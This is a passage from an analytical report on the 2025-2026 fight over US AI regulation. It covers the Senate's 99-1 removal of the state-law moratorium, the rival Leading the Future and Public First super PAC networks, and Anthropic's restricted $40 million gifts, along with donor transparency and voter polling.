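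Republican opposition decided the outcome, because Republicans had enough votes to pass the bill without Democrats. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes how the objections accumulated. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, had just helped pass a law protecting children from AI and found that the moratorium would undo it. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas, organised a letter from 17 Republican governors. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said she had voted for the budget bill without knowing it contained the provision. In the Senate, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson rebelled.

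Ted Cruz, the moratorium's chief supporter in the Senate, tried to save it through a deal with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. According to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*, the deal cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted certain state laws, including child safety laws that did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Critics pointed out that a law written to control AI systems burdens them by design, so the exemption might protect very little. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a large following on the right, and others angrily called Blackburn's office. She abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the moratorium.

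The amendment passed by 99 votes to 1 in the early hours of 1 July. The margin understates the Senate's support for the moratorium. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which also lobbied against the moratorium, told Woolf that everyone had realised "the votes weren't there", and senators gain little from voting for a measure that is sure to fail. Massoglia reports that only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed the amendment, so Cruz must have voted to remove his own provision.

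Catastrophic risk also played a small part in the victory. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* quotes Cantwell on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. Forty state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress all opposed the moratorium, united by states' rights and consumer protection. Safety groups had done much of the organising for the coalition, but its other members mostly cared about issues other than catastrophic risk.

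Supporters of preemption tried again in November, hoping to attach it to the annual defence bill. The Tech Oversight Project mocked the plan as "Zombie AI Preemption" in *ALERT* (2025). That attempt also failed within weeks, and in December Trump turned to an executive order.

A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order put pressure on states that kept their AI laws. It set up the task force in the Justice Department to sue states, and it directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered onerous, much as the Senate's moratorium would have done. The lawsuits would rest partly on a theory, promoted that September by lawyers at Andreessen Horowitz, that state AI laws may violate the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which limits states' power to restrict trade across their borders. Courts can take years to settle such questions, so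 the order did not give the industry the certainty it wanted, which only Congress could provide.

### Leading the Future and the Fairshake model

By then the industry had begun preparing for the midterms. The super PAC Leading the Future launched on 25 August 2025, eight weeks after the Senate vote. SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) lists its first backers as Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI company Perplexity. Brockman gave as an individual, and OpenAI itself was not a donor. This distinction mattered more once the company's public position began to change.

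The effort was far larger than any the industry had made before. OpenAI spent $1.8 million on federal lobbying in all of 2024. In October of that year its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave Cruz and Blackburn $3,300 each, then the individual limit per candidate per election. Blackburn later led the vote against the moratorium. A super PAC, by contrast, could spend millions to defeat a politician who voted against the industry's interests.

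Reports of Leading the Future's resources differ because they count different things. Sludge's *AI Industry Picks Up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (2025) reported the network's claim to have "amassed" $100 million at its launch, but Massoglia wrote two months later that the network still expected to raise that sum. In February 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* put contributions at $50 million. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) gave the balance from the network's April filing.

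| Date | Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $100 million | The network's own claim at launch | Sludge |
| October 2025 | $100 million | Pledges: half from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, half from Greg and Anna Brockman | Massoglia |
| February 2026 | $50 million | Money received | Los Angeles Times |
| February 2026 | Up to $125 million | Planned spending in 2026 | Los Angeles Times |
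| April 2026 | Over $51 million | Cash on hand, after another $25 million from Andreessen and Horowitz | Bloomberg Government |

Two pairs of donors accounted for the entire $100 million in pledges. Woolf reports a total of $200 million for two new super PACs, probably by combining Leading the Future with Meta's separate effort and rounding up generously. Meta planned to put $20 million into its California super PAC and $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project. The following March, a former Trump White House official started the Innovation Council with plans for a $100 million campaign, according to Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026).

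Leading the Future hired a strategist from each party. Josh Vlasto had worked for two New York Democrats, Senator Chuck Schumer and Governor Andrew Cuomo. Zac Moffatt ran digital operations for Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and heads Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* that the two chose New York, California, Illinois and Ohio as the first states.

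Vlasto was also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and Leading the Future openly copied its methods. Fairshake and its affiliates spent $133 million on congressional races in 2024, backing candidates in both parties so that the industry would have allies whoever won. Their advertisements seldom discussed cryptocurrency, which few voters cared about, and instead used whatever message would help or hurt a candidate locally. Leading the Future did the same in Texas, where its Republican arm promoted Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs.

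Fairshake also made examples of critics. It spent $10 million attacking Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, which she lost, and $40 million helping Bernie Moreno defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, who chaired the banking committee and distrusted cryptocurrency. It also supported the challengers who beat Representatives Cori Bush and Jamaal Bowman in their primaries. Doug Calidas, who runs government affairs at ARI, told the Los Angeles Times that members of both parties were "scared" that the AI industry would do the same.

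Fairshake's record is weaker evidence of its influence than its reputation suggests. It backed the winner in 52 of the 61 races where it spent at least $100,000, but like Bankman-Fried's Protect Our Future, it could choose candidates who were already likely to win. Bush and Bowman also faced heavy spending from pro-Israel groups, and Brown was a Democrat running in a state that Trump won easily.

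For the donors, though, the fear may be worth more than the victories. If a senator drops an AI bill to avoid being defeated like Sherrod Brown, no advertisement runs and the FEC has no spending to record. This influence costs little once a few candidates have lost after heavy spending against them, and it is almost impossible to measure. It also depends on politicians believing that the money caused the defeats, whether or not it did.

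There were reasons to doubt that the method would transfer to AI. An industry can more easily leave itself out of its own advertisements when its opponents cannot afford to bring it up. Cryptocurrency's critics had no comparable money, whereas advocates of AI regulation had supporters inside the industry, above all at Anthropic. Voters also had opinions about AI, which they encountered at work and in their children's schools.

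### The answer from Public First

Carson, a former Democratic representative from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican representative from Utah, founded Public First in late 2025. Carson called Leading the Future "the forcing function". He argued that "we have to engage" because its backers were trying to repeat the cryptocurrency campaign.

ARI had been effective at gathering signatures and recruiting Republican state lawmakers to join Democrats, but it could do little to protect a member of Congress who feared a $10 million attack in a primary. Public First could promise some protection. It copied the structure of its rival, Leading the Future, and aimed to raise $50 million, half of what that group had announced.

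Public First reported no donations to the FEC in 2025, and the only transfer the Los Angeles Times could find was $50,000 from the nonprofit to the Republican super PAC, which had not spent it. The safety movement had a plan for competing with Leading the Future but hardly any visible money to carry it out until February 2026, when Anthropic pledged the nonprofit $20 million, the first half of an eventual $40 million.

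Carson did not expect to match his opponents' spending. He believed Public First had the more popular position and so needed less money to win.

### How the two sides describe the dispute

In a joint statement at the launch, Vlasto and Moffatt said Leading the Future would be the "counterforce" to a "vast force" that wanted to slow AI down, keep American workers from benefiting, and create a patchwork of regulation. Spokesman Jesse Hunt later accused the other side of wanting to hand the country's technological future to "extreme ideological gatekeepers". Sacks, whose views the group broadly shared, spoke of "AI doomers".

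Public First and its allies argue that AI companies are releasing products that hurt children and threaten jobs, then spending heavily to prevent regulation. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, called preemption a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Chris MacKenzie of ARI told Woolf that members of Congress would act on AI because people were worried about "their jobs, their families, their kids".

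Each side thus describes itself as the weaker party facing a well-funded enemy. In the autumn of 2025, Leading the Future's side had far more money. The "vast force" had other strengths and had helped win a Senate vote by 99 to 1. It included 17 Republican governors and the Heritage Foundation, so it is hard to dismiss as a small group of ideologues. That description better fits the movement's core, since many of its leading members came through effective altruism, as Carrick Flynn had, and hold unusual views about the likelihood of catastrophe.

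### Testing the patchwork claim

Leading the Future mainly argues that a patchwork of state laws will slow American companies and help China overtake them. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* counts nearly 100 state AI laws in force in July 2025, with nearly 1,000 more proposals pending. But most proposals fail, as CCIA's count for 2025 showed.

The laws that pass also differ greatly in how much they could slow a leading AI laboratory. A ban on deceptive deepfakes during elections or a rule about chatbots for children may be a nuisance for the company selling the product, but it does not stop anyone from training a better model. Few laws apply to training the largest models, and those affect companies that can afford lawyers. SB 1047, the most demanding of these proposals, never took effect. A patchwork of state laws is a more serious problem for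 a small company that sells hiring or medical software in many states. Unfortunately, people often cite these small companies when they are arguing about the obligations of OpenAI and Meta.

The claim about China also assumes that state laws would delay American companies enough to change who leads. The industry was investing hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres while it made this argument, so state laws had not discouraged it much by early 2026. They might in future, if large states adopted conflicting rules on testing or liability. It is reasonable to worry about that before it happens, but supporters of SB 1047 also argued for acting before harm occurred, and the industry's trade groups had dismissed the harms that bill was meant to prevent as theoretical.

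Leading the Future argues for uniform national rules and light regulation together, so the two arguments are easy to confuse. Even if a patchwork of state laws caused severe problems, that would justify a single set of national rules but not any particular level of strictness. Congress could end the patchwork by adopting SB 1047 nationwide, for example. The group's argument for uniformity is therefore stronger than its argument for light regulation.

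### Testing the claim about public opinion

Public First's main claim is that the public agrees with it, and polls mostly support this. Carson cited surveys in which more than 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security. The Pew Research Center, which has no stake in the dispute, found that 58 percent were concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI. That was about three times as many as worried that it would go too far, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Petition Urges Democratic AI Commission to Oppose Preemption*.

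Some of the other figures are less convincing. The same release cites a Common Sense Media poll in which 81 percent of voters agreed with a statement that AI is exciting but risky, and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade." The question includes an argument against the moratorium but none for it. A balanced question would probably still find a majority against the moratorium, but we can't tell how large.

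The greater difficulty is that people can support regulation without caring much about it. A voter who wants AI rules may choose a candidate because of rent, immigration or abortion, so a super PAC that talks about those subjects can defeat a popular position without arguing against it. Leading the Future's decision to avoid AI in its advertisements suggests that its strategists did not expect the issue to win votes for their candidates or think they needed it to.

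Public First's claim about harm to children is based on real cases. In September 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine, who sued OpenAI for wrongful death, told Congress that an AI chatbot had encouraged their 16-year-old son to take his own life. The word "impunity" is an exaggeration, though, because their lawsuit relies on ordinary law that already applies to AI companies. There was less evidence of harm to workers in 2025. Polls found plenty of fear about jobs, which isn't evidence of lost jobs but may have the same effect on an election.

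These arguments also create a strategic problem for the safety movement, because protecting children from chatbots and preventing a model from helping to build a biological weapon require different laws. A well-drafted compromise could divide the 2025 coalition by keeping the state laws on children and canceling the ones on catastrophic risk, since many members would have little reason to refuse it. Cruz's deal with Blackburn was an early and clumsy attempt at this, and it failed partly because the exemption for child safety laws was so weak.

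### How the positions had moved by autumn 2026

Leading the Future's language softened as the elections approached. At its launch, the network promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" and the politicians who supported them. By February 2026 Hunt described its goal as "a smart national regulatory framework" that would protect consumers, and by autumn the network was talking about guardrails, a word its opponents had used for years. The change in language may have been a response to the polls as much as a change of mind. "Guardrails" can mean anything from a warning label to a ban, and earlier in the year the head of the network's nonprofit had supported overriding state laws without any new consumer protections.

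OpenAI made a more definite change. In September 2026, Reuters reported that the company was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. OpenAI had also asked for federal regulation in its 2024 letter against SB 1047, but the federal measures it praised relied heavily on voluntary commitments. It later supported a moratorium on state laws that came with no federal rules. Mandatory rules would go beyond both positions and would still be compatible with preemption, which OpenAI had wanted all along. The company's statement did not bind Brockman or Leading the Future.

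The safety movement had also changed its position. SB 1047 would have let the state block the release of a dangerous model, while its successor, SB 53, focused on making companies disclose and follow their own safety practices. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark supported SB 53 but said the company would "prefer a federal standard". ARI and its allies also asked Congress for comprehensive legislation, but they ruled out preemption under any circumstances. Much of the remaining disagreement between OpenAI and ARI was therefore about whether states could add stricter rules to a federal law.

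The most demanding proposal of 2026 came from outside both networks. In May more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Bannon, sent the president a letter asking him to require testing and government approval of advanced AI models before their release. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Humans First, a conservative group, organised the letter, and the prevailing view in the White House was against the proposal. Two years earlier the California committee had defended SB 1047 by pointing out that the bill did not require anyone to get government permission.

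## Anthropic's $40 million and the question of who pays

On 12 February 2026 Anthropic announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit that leads the Public First network, and on 21 July it announced another $20 million. The money gave the safety movement a way to compete with Leading the Future. It also made a campaign to regulate AI companies partly dependent on a company that would have to obey the new rules and might gain from them.

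### The gifts

In February, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted the nonprofit to promote transparency rules for the most powerful models, a federal framework that would override state laws only if it was stronger, export controls on AI chips, and targeted rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. By July, Anthropic (2026) was arguing that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that governments should be able to check companies' safety claims, fine them, and slow or block the release of a model that posed a serious risk of catastrophe.

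Between the two gifts, on 30 June, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* cites a person familiar with the matter who said Anthropic had given nothing since February, so the recent $20 million apparently came from others. The $80 million is the group's own figure, and no public filing confirms it. If it is right, three-quarters of the money came from donors other than Anthropic. The July gift would bring Anthropic's share to about 40 percent, assuming nobody else gave after the announcement.

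Anthropic's employees also donated under their own names. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC on 4 May. The gift became news in mid-July, when the Washington Examiner published *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Citation Needed's *Public First* lists five colleagues who together added $2.15 million in June. Peter Lofgren, a member of the technical staff, made the largest of these gifts, $999,900, and Jan Leike, who had led Anthropic's alignment research until May, gave $400,000.

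Others gave directly to candidates. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counts 302 donations, worth more than $880,000, from Anthropic employees to campaigns by the end of March. The average donor gave more than $12,500, which implies only about 70 donors. OpenAI employees gave a little over $300,000, and many of the largest donors there seemed to work on safety. Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, who had each written a state AI law, received the most from Anthropic's staff.

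These sums are small compared with the super PACs' millions, but a campaign can spend them on staff, rallies and its own message. Brendan Steinhauser, a political strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Transformer that candidates want this money first and super PAC support second, because a clumsy ad from an outside group can backfire.

The table combines Anthropic's announcements with dates from Citation Needed and totals that Transformer compiled from FEC filings. The last row comes from Attack of the Fanboy's *Anthropic's $900,000 California Democrats donation explained* (2026), which relays a New York Post report on a state filing.

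| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Date | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million | February 2026 | Education and policy work only |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million | July 2026 | Education and policy work only |
| Dario Amodei | Public First super PAC | $1 million | May 2026 | Election advertising |
| Five other employees | Public First super PAC | $2.15 million | June 2026 | Election advertising |
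| Daniel Ziegler, a researcher | DREAM NYC, a super PAC for Bores | $790,000 | 2026 | Election advertising |
| Employees | AnthroPAC, the company's employee-funded PAC | $360,074 | From April 2026 | Gifts to candidates |
| Anthropic | California Democratic committees and turnout groups | $900,000 | Shortly before 3 November 2026 | State party and turnout work |

Most of the candidates who received large sums from Anthropic's staff were Democrats, but Republicans also received money. Benzinga's *Anthropic Spreads Its Bets Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that Anthropic's campaign donations, probably meaning those from AnthroPAC, were split almost evenly between the parties. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*, described Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, as a new donor to Republican causes.

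### The restriction on Anthropic's money

Reporters mistook the February gift for election money. Birnbaum's Bloomberg story was headlined *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*. The mistake was natural because Anthropic had complained that the other side's political organisations had "vast resources" and had written that Public First Action was "working to fill that gap".

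Two months later, a spokesperson told Transformer that Anthropic had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections". Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* reports that neither the company nor the nonprofit had previously disclosed the restriction, and that Anthropic did so only after Transformer asked whether the donation complied with the ban on political contributions by federal contractors.

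Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon when it made the gift, according to Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), so the ban was relevant. It is unclear whether the ban covers gifts to nonprofits, but it might well cover a gift to one that finances super PACs. A cautious lawyer would have recommended restricting the gift to education and policy work. Anthropic's statement described the gift as support for the nonprofit's educational mission and did not mention the ban, so the link between the ban and the restriction is an inference, though a strong one.

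The July gift is harder to explain this way. By then Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. ABC Color's *Anthropic dona hasta 40 millones de dólares a un grupo* (2026) reports that the dispute ended with the company banned from federal contracts. Yet Anthropic described the terms more strictly than before, writing that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate for "federal, state, or local office". That goes further than the ban on political contributions by federal contractors, which exempts state and local races. Anthropic may have wanted to keep its chances of future contracts, or to stay out of campaigns as a matter of policy.

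If the terms of the $40 million reflected a policy of keeping Anthropic's corporate money out of elections, that policy had limits. The company gave the $900,000 for California Democrats directly, days before the election, and a party spokeswoman said the contributions would "help us elect Democrats up and down the ballot".

Transformer argued that the two months of confusion helped Public First at no cost, because politicians and donors had more reason to take the super PACs seriously if they believed Anthropic's money was behind them. Other donors gave more than enough to pay for a large campaign, so Transformer was too pessimistic in suspecting that the network might be a "paper tiger" without Anthropic's money.

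### How restricted money helps to pay for elections

A restricted gift can still increase what a nonprofit spends on elections. Lawyers usually interpret the limit on a 501(c)(4)'s campaigning as less than half of its spending. Suppose Public First Action had $60 million from donors other than Anthropic, as its June claim implies. It could spend almost $30 million on elections and would have to use the rest for education and lobbying. If Anthropic added $40 million for education and lobbying, the total budget would rise to $100 million, and the nonprofit could spend almost $50 million of the other donors' money on elections.

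Each dollar from Anthropic therefore lets the nonprofit spend up to 50 cents more on elections, as long as other donors provide the money. This is legal and complies with the restriction. It requires no secret arrangement, because any sensible manager would spend the restricted money first on the work it can pay for.

The dates of the nonprofit's transfers fit this account but do not prove it. Citation Needed's records show that Public First Action sent $5.5 million to its super PACs between 17 and 24 February, starting five days after Anthropic announced its gift. The 3 March primaries in North Carolina and Texas would explain the timing equally well.

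Some advertising also falls between education and campaigning. Public First Action paid for advertisements that said "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked people to call him about AI safeguards. The IRS would not necessarily count these as political activity, because they did not tell anyone how to vote. The FEC's *PUBLIC FIRST ACTION INC* page lists the nonprofit as a filer of "electioneering communications", which are broadcast advertisements that mention a federal candidate shortly before an election without urging a vote. Whether Anthropic's money could pay for such advertisements depends on the wording of its agreement with the nonprofit.

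### From the nonprofit to the super PACs

Public First Action, a nonprofit, is the main source of the network's election money. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that Jobs and Democracy, the super PAC for Democrats, had raised $20.74 million by 30 September. Public First Action supplied $15.4 million of this, recorded under two versions of its name. Another $4.05 million came from the Public First super PAC.

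The Public First super PAC mostly passes money along. According to Transformer, it had raised $4.91 million by the same date, including $1 million from the nonprofit, and had made no independent expenditures. Almost two-thirds of its money came from Anthropic employees. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave $500,000, and Kate Woolverton of Google DeepMind gave $250,000.

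The two super PACs' totals add up to $25.65 million, but that sum double-counts the $4.05 million transferred between them. They had raised $21.6 million from outside. About 76 percent of that, $16.4 million, came from the nonprofit, so the filings list no individual donor for it.

The Republican super PAC, Defending Our Values, also depended on the nonprofit. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reports that Defending Our Values received $300,000 from the Public First super PAC in the first quarter, along with gifts from a few Anthropic and Adobe employees.

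Anthropic is by far the network's largest publicly known donor, but Citation Needed is probably wrong to describe the network as "funded chiefly by the AI company Anthropic". The company's money may not go to the super PACs, and most of the $80 million that Public First Action claimed in June must have come from people it has not named.

### Whether the rules would hold back rivals

Critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to serve its own business. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that critics think the company wants to use regulation to hinder competition. They also call Amodei a hypocrite for warning about AI while building more powerful models. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports similar suspicions among members of Congress and quotes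 James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

Anthropic answers that its proposals would bring "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. Two recent bills, SB 1047 and Utah's HB 286, did apply only to developers of the largest models, so a start-up selling software built on someone else's model would not have had to do anything.

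The accusation is more plausible for companies just large enough for the law to cover. Audits, security and safety tests cost roughly the same whether a company has many customers or few. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 4 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, but 0.1 percent for one that earns $20 billion. Anthropic already does much of what it wants the law to require, so a new law would cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing.

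Anthropic's commercial interest is clearest in its July call for tighter controls on chip exports and for measures against "distillation attacks", in which a company trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. Critics mention this subject less often. Both policies have serious national security arguments in their favor, but they would also protect Anthropic from foreign competitors and from companies that want to copy its product, without limiting what Anthropic may do.

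But a company that only wanted protection would hardly ask for the government to have the power to block its products. Anthropic's models are among the most capable, so it would be one of the first companies such a law affected. According to PYMNTS, the government had already briefly shut down two of its models over security concerns, so Anthropic knew the government could use this power against it. Its record on SB 1047 also doesn't fit the accusation very well. Anthropic asked for a weaker bill and then gave the amended version lukewarm support, which looks more like an ordinary company worrying about its costs.

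None of this reveals Anthropic's motives, and it may sincerely want rules that also suit it. It is better to judge each rule by whether it would reduce the risk of a catastrophe enough to justify its drawbacks, including any harm to competition. A mandatory independent test for biological weapons risk could meet that standard even if Anthropic proposed it for selfish reasons.

The accelerationists also complain that Anthropic started the spending war. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune (2026) that Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic's work on AI legislation, and that without it he did not think "any of this would have happened necessarily". This overstates the company's role. Advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047 while Anthropic was still asking for changes, and a broad coalition fought the moratorium on state laws. The industry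 would have had opponents without Anthropic, but they would have had much less money.

### Which network hides more

Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. In April, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* pointed out that the group had nevertheless sent at least $5.5 million to super PACs without revealing who gave it. The restriction on Anthropic's gift meant the money had to come from other donors. Transformer is not a hostile outlet, since its main donor is Coefficient Giving, whose employees have also given to Bores and Wiener.

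Cohen, the Berkeley researcher, told Transformer that using a nonprofit this way "seems pretty standard". He is right about American politics in general, but Leading the Future's super PAC takes money directly from named donors and then funds the group's nonprofit, Build American AI. Public First sends most of its money the other way, from the nonprofit to the super PACs.

| | Public First network | Leading the Future network |
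|---|---|---|
| Main route of the money | From the nonprofit to the super PACs | From the super PAC to the nonprofit |
| Largest known donors | Anthropic, $40 million, restricted | Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm, $50 million; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million |
| Donors to the nonprofit | Anthropic; the others are not public | Leading the Future; any others are not public |
| Network's own claim of money raised | Over $80 million, June 2026 | Over $140 million, April 2026 |

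On election advertising, Leading the Future is clearly more transparent. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports the group's donor figures from FEC records, where anyone could have found them before voting.

Public First also hid its role in Manny Rutinel's congressional primary in Colorado. Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* reports that the nonprofit gave $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, which then advertised in the race. Neither group announced the transfer before the vote. A spokesperson confirmed it afterwards and said Latino Victory Fund had chosen the advertisements.

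Leading the Future's disclosures are also incomplete. It claims $140 million, including affiliated groups, far more than the $75 million that Reuters attributes to its largest donors. The Brockmans later withdrew a pledge of another $25 million. The AI company Perplexity, a federal contractor, gave $100,000 through a legally separate entity called Perplex AI. According to Transformer, Build American AI almost certainly has donors it hasn't named.

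There is some doubt about whether OpenAI is one of the funders. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, wrote to the publication in May that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". Jesse Hunt, the network's spokesman, replied that none of its groups had ever received money from OpenAI. Leamer may have been using the company's name as shorthand for its president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI maintains that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity. Amodei's $1 million raises the same question on a smaller scale, since people will associate a chief executive's gift with his company however the filing lists it.

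Both nonprofits can pay for issue advertisements without naming their donors, and Anthropic deserves some credit for announcing its gifts. But for advertisements that support or oppose candidates, the main subject of disclosure law, Public First conceals much more.

Transparency about AI models and transparency about donors both let outsiders check what a powerful organisation tells them. One can still defend Public First's approach on the grounds that the public needs to know about a dangerous model because it could hurt people, while a donor to Public First Action does not pose that sort of danger. Public First could answer the criticism easily by having its large donors give directly to the super PACs, as Amodei, Leike and Woolverton did.

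### Whether the movement has become Anthropic's political arm

Many people already treat Public First as part of Anthropic. In November the Russian technology site ixbt.com reported on Public First's plans under the headline *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США* (2026) ("Anthropic is preparing a political campaign against Big Tech before the US elections"). Earle called the nonprofit a super PAC, which would have made Anthropic's gifts look like election spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) included Anthropic among the AI companies, executives and investors that had given over $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups, even though the company wants stricter rules.

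The policy writer Anton Leicht blames the movement's narrowness. He argues that few advocacy nonprofits had credible political operatives in charge when Anthropic looked for a group to fund, or when employees of AI companies looked for advice on where to give. Public First's early lead then made it the obvious choice for the next donor. A safety advocate who disagrees with its choice of candidates has few alternatives of similar size.

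Supporters reply that the alternative was to let Leading the Future spend unopposed. One supporter, writing as danieleth, argued in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that Public First could be effective with much less money than its rival. The first advertisements in a primary make an unknown candidate familiar, while later ones have the harder task of persuading voters who have already heard of the candidate. If so, a smaller group can cancel much of a larger group's advantage. Cohen also told Transformer that he gave to "counteract" the industry's political spending.

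This is a good argument for having a safety super PAC but a weaker one for relying on one company's money and employees, especially if the June figure is right and donors outside Anthropic had provided $60 million, because the network could then have run a large campaign without the company. Those donors might have given less, though, if Anthropic hadn't gone first.

The best test of Public First's independence would be a bill on which its interests differ from those of Anthropic, its best-known donor, and a preemption bill could be one. Anthropic would accept a federal law that cancels state laws if the federal safeguards are stronger. In 2027, Public First plans to push for federal laws that leave states free to write their own rules, according to ixbt.com. A company operating in all fifty states would save money under a single standard, while a movement that fears catastrophe might want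 states to be able to go further. If Congress offers strong federal rules in exchange for preemption, Public First may have to choose between its own position and Anthropic's.

### What voters make of Anthropic

The evidence suggests that most voters don't know Anthropic well enough to see it as the responsible AI company, a reputation that might make its support help a candidate. In May, Politico's *Poll* (Doherty, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reported that the public was broadly sceptical of both AI and cryptocurrency, which could cause trouble for candidates who benefit from either industry's money. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), Politico's pollster is a London research firm also called Public First, so its results are easy to mistake for the American group's.

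That finding concerns the industry as a whole. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), also from May, asked about individual companies and found that most respondents had little to say because they did not know enough to tell the companies apart.

A survey of 1,566 registered voters in the same month was worse for Anthropic. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports that voters viewed Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI unfavourably, by margins of 20 to 42 points. When asked which of eight companies they most trusted to develop AI responsibly, 59 percent chose none or were unsure. Google came first with 10 percent, so fewer than one voter in ten chose Anthropic, which has built its reputation on safety. Amodei's net rating was minus 33 points, better than the minus 51 of his main rival, Sam Altman of OpenAI.

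Some polls show more favorable views of Anthropic. The company ranked fifteenth for reputation among the 100 most visible brands in the Axios Harris Poll, and Axios (2026) concluded that the public does not view all AI companies equally. Reputation polls usually ask people to rate companies they already know, which may explain the difference. In March, Change Research found that nearly half of voters sided with Anthropic against Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth over military use of its models. The question described a dispute in which the company had refused to build surveillance tools, and few voters will have those details in mind when they see a campaign advertisement.

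The distinction matters because opponents can attack any candidate who benefits from AI money. In October a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio found that about three-quarters would be less likely to support a candidate funded by super PACs backed by AI companies or their executives. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* notes that one of the poll's sponsors was Guardrails Action, which campaigns against such money. People also tend to overstate how much a single fact would change their vote. Still, the poll question made no exception for companies that want regulation, and a rival's ad wouldn't either.

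In a survey that Anthropic published, only 15 percent of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. This low trust supports the company's case for regulation, but it also gives candidates a reason to be wary of the company's help.

### The stock market listing

Anthropic's political giving could become much larger if the company goes public. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that the company has confidentially filed for a listing, after investors valued it at $965 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that by August Anthropic was aiming for a $2 trillion valuation and had more than 2,500 employees who stood to become rich. In late October, Reuters described the listing as still in preparation.

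If Anthropic were worth $2 trillion, its $40 million for Public First Action would be 0.002 percent of its value. Its employees' donations may matter more. If they sold $10 billion of stock, or 0.5 percent of the company, and gave 1 percent of the proceeds to political groups, they would give $100 million, more than Public First Action claimed to have raised from all donors by the end of June. Many of them are connected to effective altruism and have already pledged to give away much of their wealth.

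Tax law may push this money towards the least transparent type of organisation. Donors who sell stock at a profit to give cash to a campaign owe capital gains tax on the sale. They avoid that tax if they give the stock itself to a 501(c)(4), as Transformer explained in a correction to its article on employees' donations. A newly rich employee would therefore have a financial reason to choose Public First Action over a candidate.

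A listing would also make the conflict of interest more personal. An employee with most of their savings in Anthropic stock benefits when a law helps the company, whatever the reason for the donation. Anthropic seems aware of the problem. Fortune reports that the company has begun asking job applicants how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero.

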